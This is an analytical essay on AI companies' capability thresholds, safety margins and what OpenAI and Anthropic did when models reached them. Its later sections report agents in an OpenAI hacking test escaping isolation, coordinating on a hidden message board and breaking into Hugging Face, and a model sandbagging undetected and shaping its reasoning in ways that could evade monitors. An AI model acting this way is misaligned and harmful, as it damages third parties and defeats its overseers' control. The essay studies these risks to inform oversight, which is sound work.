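NASA's engineers were learning too. Vaughan told the Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that engineers "really learn by doing", and that their job was to understand the anomalies and correct them. They ran tests and learned how much damage an O-ring could survive. Accident investigations give a one-sided picture of such work because, as Vaughan warns in *System Effects*, hindsight draws attention to whatever led to the disaster and away from the mistakes that people avoided. NASA also grounded the shuttle for faults it saw as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. Nobody writes a report on an accepted anomaly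 that stayed harmless, so the O-rings can't show how often accepting an anomaly is a mistake.

A team that is learning treats a failed prediction as evidence against its other assumptions too, while a habituated team looks for the narrowest explanation that lets it carry on. Thiokol had calculated that erosion would reach at most 0.090 inches, but the April 1985 flight produced 0.171. Mulloy explained that a weak leak test had missed a faulty seal near the nozzle, and that the stronger test adopted since would catch such a fault. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked whether the failed prediction shouldn't also have cast doubt on the matching analysis for the joints between the booster segments, one of which failed on Challenger.

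An AI developer can check whether it is learning from its releases by writing down before each one what it expects to happen. Suppose the developer of Model 6 predicts that its filters will stop 95% of dangerous requests and that outsiders will need at least a month to get round them. If the filters perform as predicted, the developer has a reason to trust the same method for Model 7. If somebody gets round them in two days, a developer that is learning will tighten its safeguards or delay Model 7. A developer that dismisses both this failure and the next one as unlucky exceptions is probably getting used to failure.

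The direction of the changes is another clue, though not a decisive one. New evidence should sometimes show that a danger is greater than people thought, so a developer whose standards only loosen needs a good explanation, though it may have one if its first thresholds were very cautious. Another clue is whether the harm itself has fallen or only the attention it gets, which is the test Moore and colleagues used for the weather. If reports of AI-assisted break-ins keep rising while system cards devote less space to them, people have stopped noticing the problem without solving it.

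A developer could also test for habituation directly. It could give two groups of equally qualified experts the same full evidence on Model 10, including test results, incident records and lessons from earlier releases. One group would have approved Models 6 to 9, and the other would never have reviewed a model in the series. If the groups reached the same decision, small steps probably hadn't distorted the experienced reviewers' judgement. If the newcomers were much more alarmed, the developer would have to ask the experienced reviewers what they knew that wasn't in the evidence. If they couldn't say, their confidence would probably come from having approved the four previous models.

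## How a threshold is set and how reaching it is judged

Rules written before a model exists can protect a developer from its own drifting standards, but only if they leave little room for later judgment. A capability threshold leaves more room than its name suggests, because the developer can't measure the danger itself. It measures a proxy instead, and people have to judge how good that proxy is.

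### From a feared harm to a decision

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, for example, is meant to identify an ability that would make severely harmful attacks more likely, before such an attack happens. Testing that ability directly would mean having a model attack real companies, so OpenAI gives the model hacking exercises instead. It decides beforehand what score on an exercise should count as a warning that the model may have the ability, and people then judge whether the warning is correct.

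| Link | OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Which harms deserve a threshold |
| Capability | Removing the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyberattacks | Which ability would bring the harm about |
| Test | Automated exercises, with expert testing if needed | Whether success in an exercise predicts success against real targets |
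| Score | An "indicative threshold" for each automated test | How high to set it |
| Decision | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and OpenAI's leadership decides | Whether the score means what it seems to mean |

A harm can lack a threshold because nobody can test for it. OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that it can measure and that meet its other conditions. It considers nuclear weapons a severe risk but has no threshold for them, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information.

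The test result depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's abilities. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, gives it the best tools available, and still treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to make the same model do more. The result also depends on how much testers spend on running the model. In one set of hacking tests, models got up to 59% further when testers let them process 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 10 million, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A developer could therefore keep a model below a threshold by ending the test early.

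The finding of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" as well as test scores, so a closer look by experts could overturn a high score. That is sensible when a test is faulty, but it also lets a group that has approved the last five models find a reason to discount the sixth model's score.

### Three companies' wording on cyberattacks

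The leading developers don't agree on what counts as a dangerous cybersecurity ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the developers' wording and tries to derive a common minimum. The table summarizes each threshold.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove existing limits on the scale of cyberattacks, by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | None |
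| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal | None |
| Google DeepMind | Help people with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, version 3 | No cyber threshold | – |

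OpenAI defines its High threshold by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by what would happen as a result. Testers can check an ability more directly than a consequence, which also depends on how many people attack and how well others defend themselves. The same model could reach OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's, for example if defenders used it to repair flaws as fast as attackers used it to find them. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless think the two thresholds describe roughly the same danger and could share a minimum. OpenAI's Critical threshold has no counterpart at the other two companies.

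Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided, and version 3 dropped the subject. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into and take over a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI applied the safeguards for its High threshold. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply. Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview more tightly than OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5, though only OpenAI had a rule that outsiders could hold it to.

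All of the written thresholds depend on words that readers could apply differently, such as "reasonably hardened", "many" and "severe". For example, it is unclear whether a model that breaks into two well-protected systems, or even five, has broken into "many".

### Critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, it works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the minimum set of abilities the model would need to do so. It has such levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation and for automated AI research.

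Since April 2026, the framework has also included tracked capability levels, which are lower than the critical levels and cover harm that is "significant but not severe". It doesn't quantify "significant" or "severe". Of the two tracked levels so far, one covers the same weapons as the critical level, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get round basic oversight and to discover and use facts about its own situation.

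When a model reaches either kind of level, Google DeepMind assesses the remaining risk as usual. At a critical level, it must also write a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable degree. It also recommends a degree of protection against theft for each critical level, with the strictest for a model that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost.

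A series of models can all get the verdict "not reached" while their abilities climb. A lower level can help, because readers then learn of the change before it becomes severe. Cyberattacks have no tracked level, however, so the published verdict in that field can still jump straight from nothing to critical.

### Putting a figure on the harm

Anterola and colleagues argue that developers should base thresholds for misuse on expected harm. For each kind of attack, an analyst multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a successful attack causes. The analyst does this calculation both with and without AI, and the difference is the harm AI adds.

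Their figures for ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock up a company's data and demand payment, are a simple example. The figures assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview is open to the public and that it lets people make 10% more attempts.

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100 billion |
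| Extra attempts with AI | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |

Total harm rises from $100 billion to $112 billion, so subtracting the baseline leaves $12 billion a year.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI also raised the success rate of the original 50,000 attempts to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion. The 60% comes from Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts on the simulated network. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each phase of an attack, which gave 8.4%. At that rate, the extra attempts would cause only $1.7 billion of harm.

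One research group's method puts the added harm from public access at $67.9 billion a year across ten kinds of attack. The researchers compare this with $1 billion, the damage from a single incident that counts as catastrophic under California law. But they obtained some inputs by dividing up an estimate of $500 billion for all cybercrime, which could itself be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they stress that the others are their own illustrative guesses. They also leave out any help AI gives defenders.

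The total depends far less on how good the model is at the hardest attacks than on who can use it. A model that never completed the simulated network would still add $49.9 billion, about 50 times the reference figure, compared with $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's total would fall to about $0.3 billion if only vetted customers could use the model, assuming the vetting works as well as Anterola and colleagues suppose. The method is therefore better at showing what a developer should find out about its safeguards than at identifying the first dangerous model.

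They therefore propose a trigger based on completed simulated attacks rather than the dollar figures. A developer would add safeguards once a model completed the whole attack in at least some attempts, with 100 million tokens for each. No model had done so before 2026.

### Why biology gets no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that they couldn't yet set a figure. Cybercrime happens constantly, so analysts can compare an estimate with reports of real break-ins and correct it. They can't do this for sophisticated biological attacks, because almost none have been attempted, nobody has observed how often attempts are completed, and the number of casualties is hypothetical.

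Biological tests also have no equivalent of the simulated network. Making and using a biological weapon involves several stages, from choosing an agent to spreading it, and most tests cover only the knowledge needed for the early ones. If an attacker has a 50% chance of drawing up a sound plan and a 1% chance of then completing the laboratory and delivery work, the overall chance of success is 0.5%. A model that made every plan sound would raise it only to 1%, because the practical work would be just as hard. A model could therefore get top marks on written questions and add little danger, or help with the practical work in ways the questions don't detect. Laboratory robots and AI tools for designing proteins are already making some of the practical stages easier.

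Anthropic's trials with people come closest to a full test. They measure how much a model's help improves the plans people write. Anthropic had set a twofold improvement as a warning sign. The improvement was 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Claude Opus 4.5. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, appeared slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published margins of error, so 1.97 may not differ meaningfully from 2, or from 1.82. Claude Opus 4.6 may also have recognised that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

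Anterola and colleagues say the gap would be filled by having a varied panel of experts estimate how much a model helps at each of the practical stages and state their uncertainty. Until those estimates exist, a precise number for biology would only make a guess look more certain than it is.

### How far below the threshold to act

A developer that waits for a score to reach the threshold will often act too late, because the test may give too low a score and the next model may be finished before the next full test. The developer therefore needs a safety margin, a gap between the score that triggers action and the threshold.

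Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 70 and its models' scores rise by 4 points with each release. It runs a full test on every third release and only light checks on the others. The full test can be off by 5 points either way. Between full tests, ability rises by 3 × 4 = 12 points. Adding the 5 points of error gives a margin of 17, so the trigger must be no higher than 53. The table compares this with a trigger at 60, assuming in each case that the model scored one point below the trigger.

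| | Trigger at 53 | Trigger at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the full test | 52 | 59 |
| True ability, if the test read 5 points low | 57 | 64 |
| Next release | 61 | 68 |
| Second release | 65 | 72 |
| Third release, when the next full test is due | 69 | 76 |

If the trigger is set at 60, the second release goes out above the threshold of 70 after only light checks. If it is set at 53, even the third model is still below 70 when its full test begins. A margin of 13 points would be enough to protect the public from the two lightly checked releases, but the developer's staff might then be working with a third model that had crossed the threshold before anyone tested it.

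The developer can narrow the margin by testing more often or more accurately. A full test of every release would reduce it from 17 points to 9. With the 17-point margin, a model with a true ability of 48 could score 53 and set off the alarm, although the series wouldn't reach 70 for another six releases. After several early alarms, staff may stop taking them seriously.

The calculation also assumes steady progress. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. If scores could rise by that much, 49 points, between full tests, the margin would have to be 54 points and the trigger would fall to 16, a score GPT-5 had already passed. OpenAI said it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach the High level, in effect giving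 up on a margin.

Google DeepMind's framework sets "alert thresholds" slightly below each critical level to catch a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. The company may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up. If a model sets off an alert but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level, it may also update the alert threshold. This is the right correction if the threshold was set too low, but a team that had grown used to alerts would do the same. The framework gives no figure for the minimum margin between an alert threshold and a critical level.

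### When tests stop reassuring

Most tests of dangerous ability are easier than the real task, so a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that can't break into a practice system almost certainly can't break into a well-defended bank, but success on the practice system doesn't show that a model could break into the bank.

For years, developers relied on low scores as evidence that their models were safe to release. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had so far been confident in releasing its models because of their limitations. By July 2026, the best models scored about 93% on Cybench, a widely used set of hacking exercises. Anterola and colleagues left Cybench out of their proposal because it could no longer separate one strong model from another. Once a test is saturated in this way, developers can't use it to show that a strong model lacks a dangerous capability.

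*Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI further tested its model Astra after it scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public, partly because it worried that Astra might have seen some of the original answers in training. Experts then set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had said in August only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, but on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached it.

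The burden of proof shifted in the weeks between those statements. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. Requiring a developer to act until it can rule out danger also gives it better incentives, because it then benefits from building a harder test that a safe model would fail. If it had to act only on proof of danger, it would benefit from testing less.

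The drawback is that precautions sometimes apply to models that don't need them and to people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems.

A low score on a hard test may not rule out danger if the model can fail on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing. When nobody pushed it, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. Under OpenAI's framework, testers can address deliberate underperformance by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model could have scored.

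### Naming the moment of crossing

Results from the simulated company network show why people can disagree about when a model crosses a threshold, even when they accept the same test. Each model in the table could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
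| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Opus 4.6 would have reached a threshold of half the steps in February, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have reached a threshold of one complete attack in April. Those two models completed the same number of steps on average, but Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, three times as often as GPT-5.5. In an earlier evaluation, it completed the attack in three of ten.

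Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. GPT-5.5's two successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A model with a true rate of 20% would fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time, so Opus 4.6 might already have been able to complete the attack occasionally. Testers first saw a complete attack in April 2026, but models may have become capable of one earlier.

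When no test gives a clear answer, experts decide. For Mythos Preview, specialists reviewed plans for biological weapons that people had made with the model's help, and judged that no single plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. For Astra, OpenAI's experts had to decide whether the model's successes against a browser and an operating system, together with its other results, showed that it could attack "many" well-protected systems. Experts can notice things that a score may not reflect, such as a fatal mistake in a plan or an attack that would work elsewhere. But outsiders can't repeat the experts' reasoning as they could repeat a test, and a panel given the same evidence a year earlier might have reached a different answer.

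Experts on automated AI research face an additional difficulty because the best evidence is inside the company. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in this field if it helps as much as giving each OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Google DeepMind says it may use information about how much AI is speeding up its own research. The companies' researchers are therefore best placed to judge, but they have a stake in the next model and may not clearly remember how fast they worked in 2024.

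### Numbers and words

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months, which anyone with the scores could check. They derived it from the companies' wording. Anthropic's threshold involves doubling the rate of progress, which produces twelve extra months of progress over a year. Progress at five times the normal rate produces the same gain in three months, and OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to a fivefold speed-up lasting "several months".

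They then applied it to Mythos Preview, using an index that combines many tests of ability. Anthropic's best score had risen 16 points in the 134 days up to Mythos Preview's release, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast as the trend, well short of five times.

An advantage of using a number is that anyone can repeat this calculation and dispute its inputs. The calculation also shows why the baseline has to stay fixed. Anthropic's models were already gaining about 35 points a year between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Compared with that pace, the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was an acceleration of only about 1.5 times. If the baseline is always the most recent trend, progress can speed up indefinitely without ever counting as a break from the trend.

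A developer can also manipulate a measurement without lying. It could delay a release to make progress look slower, or choose a convenient number of attempts. Under the proposed cyber trigger, one complete attack is enough, since it proves that the success rate isn't zero. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of setting off the trigger in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Anterola and colleagues therefore want the number of attempts, the tokens allowed and the software around the model fixed in advance.

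Numerical thresholds also go out of date faster than verbal ones. A threshold of 90% on Cybench would have looked demanding when models solved few of its exercises, but every leading model would now reach it. OpenAI wrote its definition of Critical in April 2025 and could still apply it to Astra 17 months later, after the model had got full marks on one of the tests. The definition lasted because it describes the danger without specifying a test, but that also leaves room to argue that the word "many" in the definition means more systems than the latest model has broken into.

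A developer can reduce both problems by defining the danger in words and using numbers to decide when people must act. It would publish the trigger score and the test conditions before testing begins. A score above the trigger would require safeguards unless a named person publicly explained why the test was wrong. A score below it would not by itself exempt the model from safeguards. The developer could replace a saturated test without changing the definition, provided it ran the old and new tests on the same model so that others could see whether the change had made the threshold harder to reach.

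## What happened when models reached a threshold

The test of a threshold is whether reaching it changes what the developer does. Anthropic faced this test with its weapons threshold in 2025, and OpenAI with its cyberattack threshold in 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic also restricted a model although no threshold required it to, and nine weeks later it released a model of the same class to the public.

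### Anthropic activates ASL-3

Anthropic's policy used to sort safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Every model before Claude Opus 4 was released under level 2 (ASL-2), which meant training the model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protecting its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to withstand skilled attackers who don't work for a government. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced that Opus 4 would be the first model released under ASL-3 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

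Anthropic applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 without knowing whether the model's capabilities required them. Its policy required ASL-3 if a model had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company was still studying the model and might remove the safeguards if it turned out to be below the threshold.

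The main safeguard was a set of classifiers to block help with weapons. Anthropic aimed them at universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer most dangerous questions in a field, and didn't try to stop someone from learning a single fact such as the formula for sarin. It also applied more than 100 security controls to the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which works because the weights are so large. If the weights filled a terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, giving the company time to notice.

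Anthropic announced no delay to Opus 4. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3 safeguards, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company started preparing them anyway because it expected a coming model to need them. The threshold therefore changed the conditions of the release, partly by making the company prepare early.

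Anthropic had also just made one of those conditions easier to meet. On 14 May, eight days before the announcement, it amended a footnote about which attackers ASL-3 security did not have to stop. The exclusion had covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and Anthropic widened it to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and theft by employees with legitimate access is among the hardest kinds to prevent. But relaxing the standard so soon before it first applied gives outsiders reason to wonder whether Anthropic could have met the original.

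Anthropic was still unsure about the same threshold when it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and again applied the safeguards as a precaution. By September it was treating Claude Fable 5.1 as having reached the threshold. Anthropic does let some users work without the classifiers.

Anthropic handled its threshold for automated AI research in a similar way. If a model crossed it, the company would have to identify the risks of the model pursuing its own aims and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, because it had promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write one for every clearly stronger frontier model.

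### OpenAI's first High model

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below its High threshold for cybersecurity but that models would probably cross it in the near future. On 5 February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity.

Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, however, states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, and was acting because it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and offered its advanced abilities to vetted users. Monitors also look for suspicious activity and send risky requests to GPT-5.2, a weaker model, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

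Outside tests suggest that OpenAI acted early. In CyScenarioBench, a set of exercises from the security company Irregular, a model must plan and carry out an attack from beginning to end. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios and describes High as a conservative posture for deployment.

The High level also turned out to cover a wide range of capability. A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 27% on CyScenarioBench, and OpenAI still rated it High. The exercises may have changed in between, but the rating doesn't show any difference between the two models. OpenAI did strengthen the safeguards within the level. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse, and covered more of the universal jailbreaks that its automated attackers had found.

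### The Hugging Face incident

The worst known failure of control at OpenAI involved models that it had not rated Critical. In July 2026, AI agents taking an internal OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release. Some agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

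The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could install software from a store inside OpenAI's network. On 12 May, during training, one of them left a note there asking others for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent got the store to fetch things from the internet for it. By 26 June, agents had administrator access to the store, and on 4 July they overloaded it and it failed. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the company restarted its hacking tests.

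On 8 July, the agents set up a new message board. They were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. One agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online, and others used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. By 12 July, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of those servers. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July.

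Redwood Research, which investigated with METR, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face. Some agents noticed the attack was wrong and refused to join. Others had doubts but carried on after another agent told them to go ahead.

OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development for a Critical model, but the company rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High. It applied safeguards to customers and to much of its own work, but not to these tests, where it gave its models the most dangerous tasks. It also wasn't running the monitors that read a model's reasoning. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

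There had been warnings in late May, when one team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with the failed store in July didn't know that the board existed. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their investigation therefore didn't cover the missed warnings in May. They had good access to material from that week in July, including more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and Redwood said the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations.

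### Astra, from suspicion to release

OpenAI was still repairing its research systems when tests of a different model, Astra, gave it a new reason for concern.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, and paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, and said its largest planned training run was still on hold |
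| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra had reached Critical |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the newest models meant for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls it the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and links it to the framework, which committed the company to stop at Critical until it had worked out further protection. But on 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had paused this training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems. The threshold doesn't fully explain the pause, since an embarrassing break-in would probably have led to some pause without it.

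The rules specific to Astra show the threshold's own effect more clearly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company already required monitoring whenever a model as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After 7 August, it extended this to every use of Astra with tools. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, and OpenAI's willingness to accept this suggests that it treated Critical as more than a label.

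Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. OpenAI hadn't announced a release date, so outsiders can't calculate how long the delay was, but the release came only 27 days after the warning.

OpenAI applied the stricter rules when it suspected that Astra might be Critical, before it made the designation. It restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra four days before it confirmed the suspicion, and the designation itself delayed the release by at most two days. A rule about ruling out danger should work this way, but it means that the decisive judgement in September was whether the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI made that judgement itself.

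At launch, Astra could help with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked requests to build attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got its advanced cyber abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to other defenders through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue.

### Did the safeguards keep pace?

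In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only the model's own refusals, and the classifiers around it should catch some of the requests it doesn't refuse.

Astra is also better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, so each request it doesn't refuse is more useful to an attacker. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates for both models on CyScenarioBench and on FrontierCyber, a set of tasks on real software and hardware. Multiplying each rate by the share of requests that the model didn't refuse gives a crude estimate of how often an attacker would get past the refusals and succeed.

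| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds | Astra succeeds | Sol, after refusals | Astra, after refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 7.0% | 3.3% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 11.1% | 5.0% |

On this estimate, the better refusals roughly cancelled the gain in ability on easy tasks and more than cancelled it on the others. (Neither model solved any of the hardest tasks, which Irregular calls Elite.)

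The estimate probably makes Astra look better than it is. OpenAI says it built its fixed set of jailbreaks by having other models attack earlier versions of GPT, so it expected the older models to do worse. If the 91.5% comes from those prompts, part of the improvement comes from the choice of test. However, half the prompts in that set came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned the test. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, eight attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success.

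Refusals don't help when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, as it did at Hugging Face. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But on 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. By then OpenAI had added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests didn't establish reliable behaviour elsewhere.

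OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this safeguard works less well on Astra, which is less likely to write down incriminating information. Astra also has more control over how it writes its reasoning. When testers told models to write their reasoning in an unusual way, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 16.1% of them, and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide it. OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions overall.

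### GPT-6.2 Astra and the British test

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Two weeks later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described how both models had done on its hardest simulated company network.

AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The designers had planted a route for an attacker to find in earlier networks, but not in this one. The models had to obtain a protected form of an administrator's password without being told how.

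| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

The test was artificial in ways that helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also describes a mistake in the network's settings that let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than its results show.

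The result supports OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job as GPT-6 Astra in about a third of the time and for 61% less money, but OpenAI rates both models Critical, the highest level in its framework. Even if the next model is much better at hacking, it can't cross another cyber threshold unless OpenAI adds one.

Preventing misuse now depends entirely on the safeguards. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that OpenAI told the press the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits than the one AISI tested, and that users need separate vetting for its cyber functions. AISI measured what the model can do without those limits, so its test couldn't show how well they hold.

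### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. In AISI's first tests, it solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises and became the first model to complete a simulated attack that takes a human professional about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. A newer version later succeeded in three of ten attempts to attack a simulated industrial control system, a test no model had passed before, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

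Because no threshold required the restriction, Anthropic could decide differently next time, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models for part of June, but the arrangement continued. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

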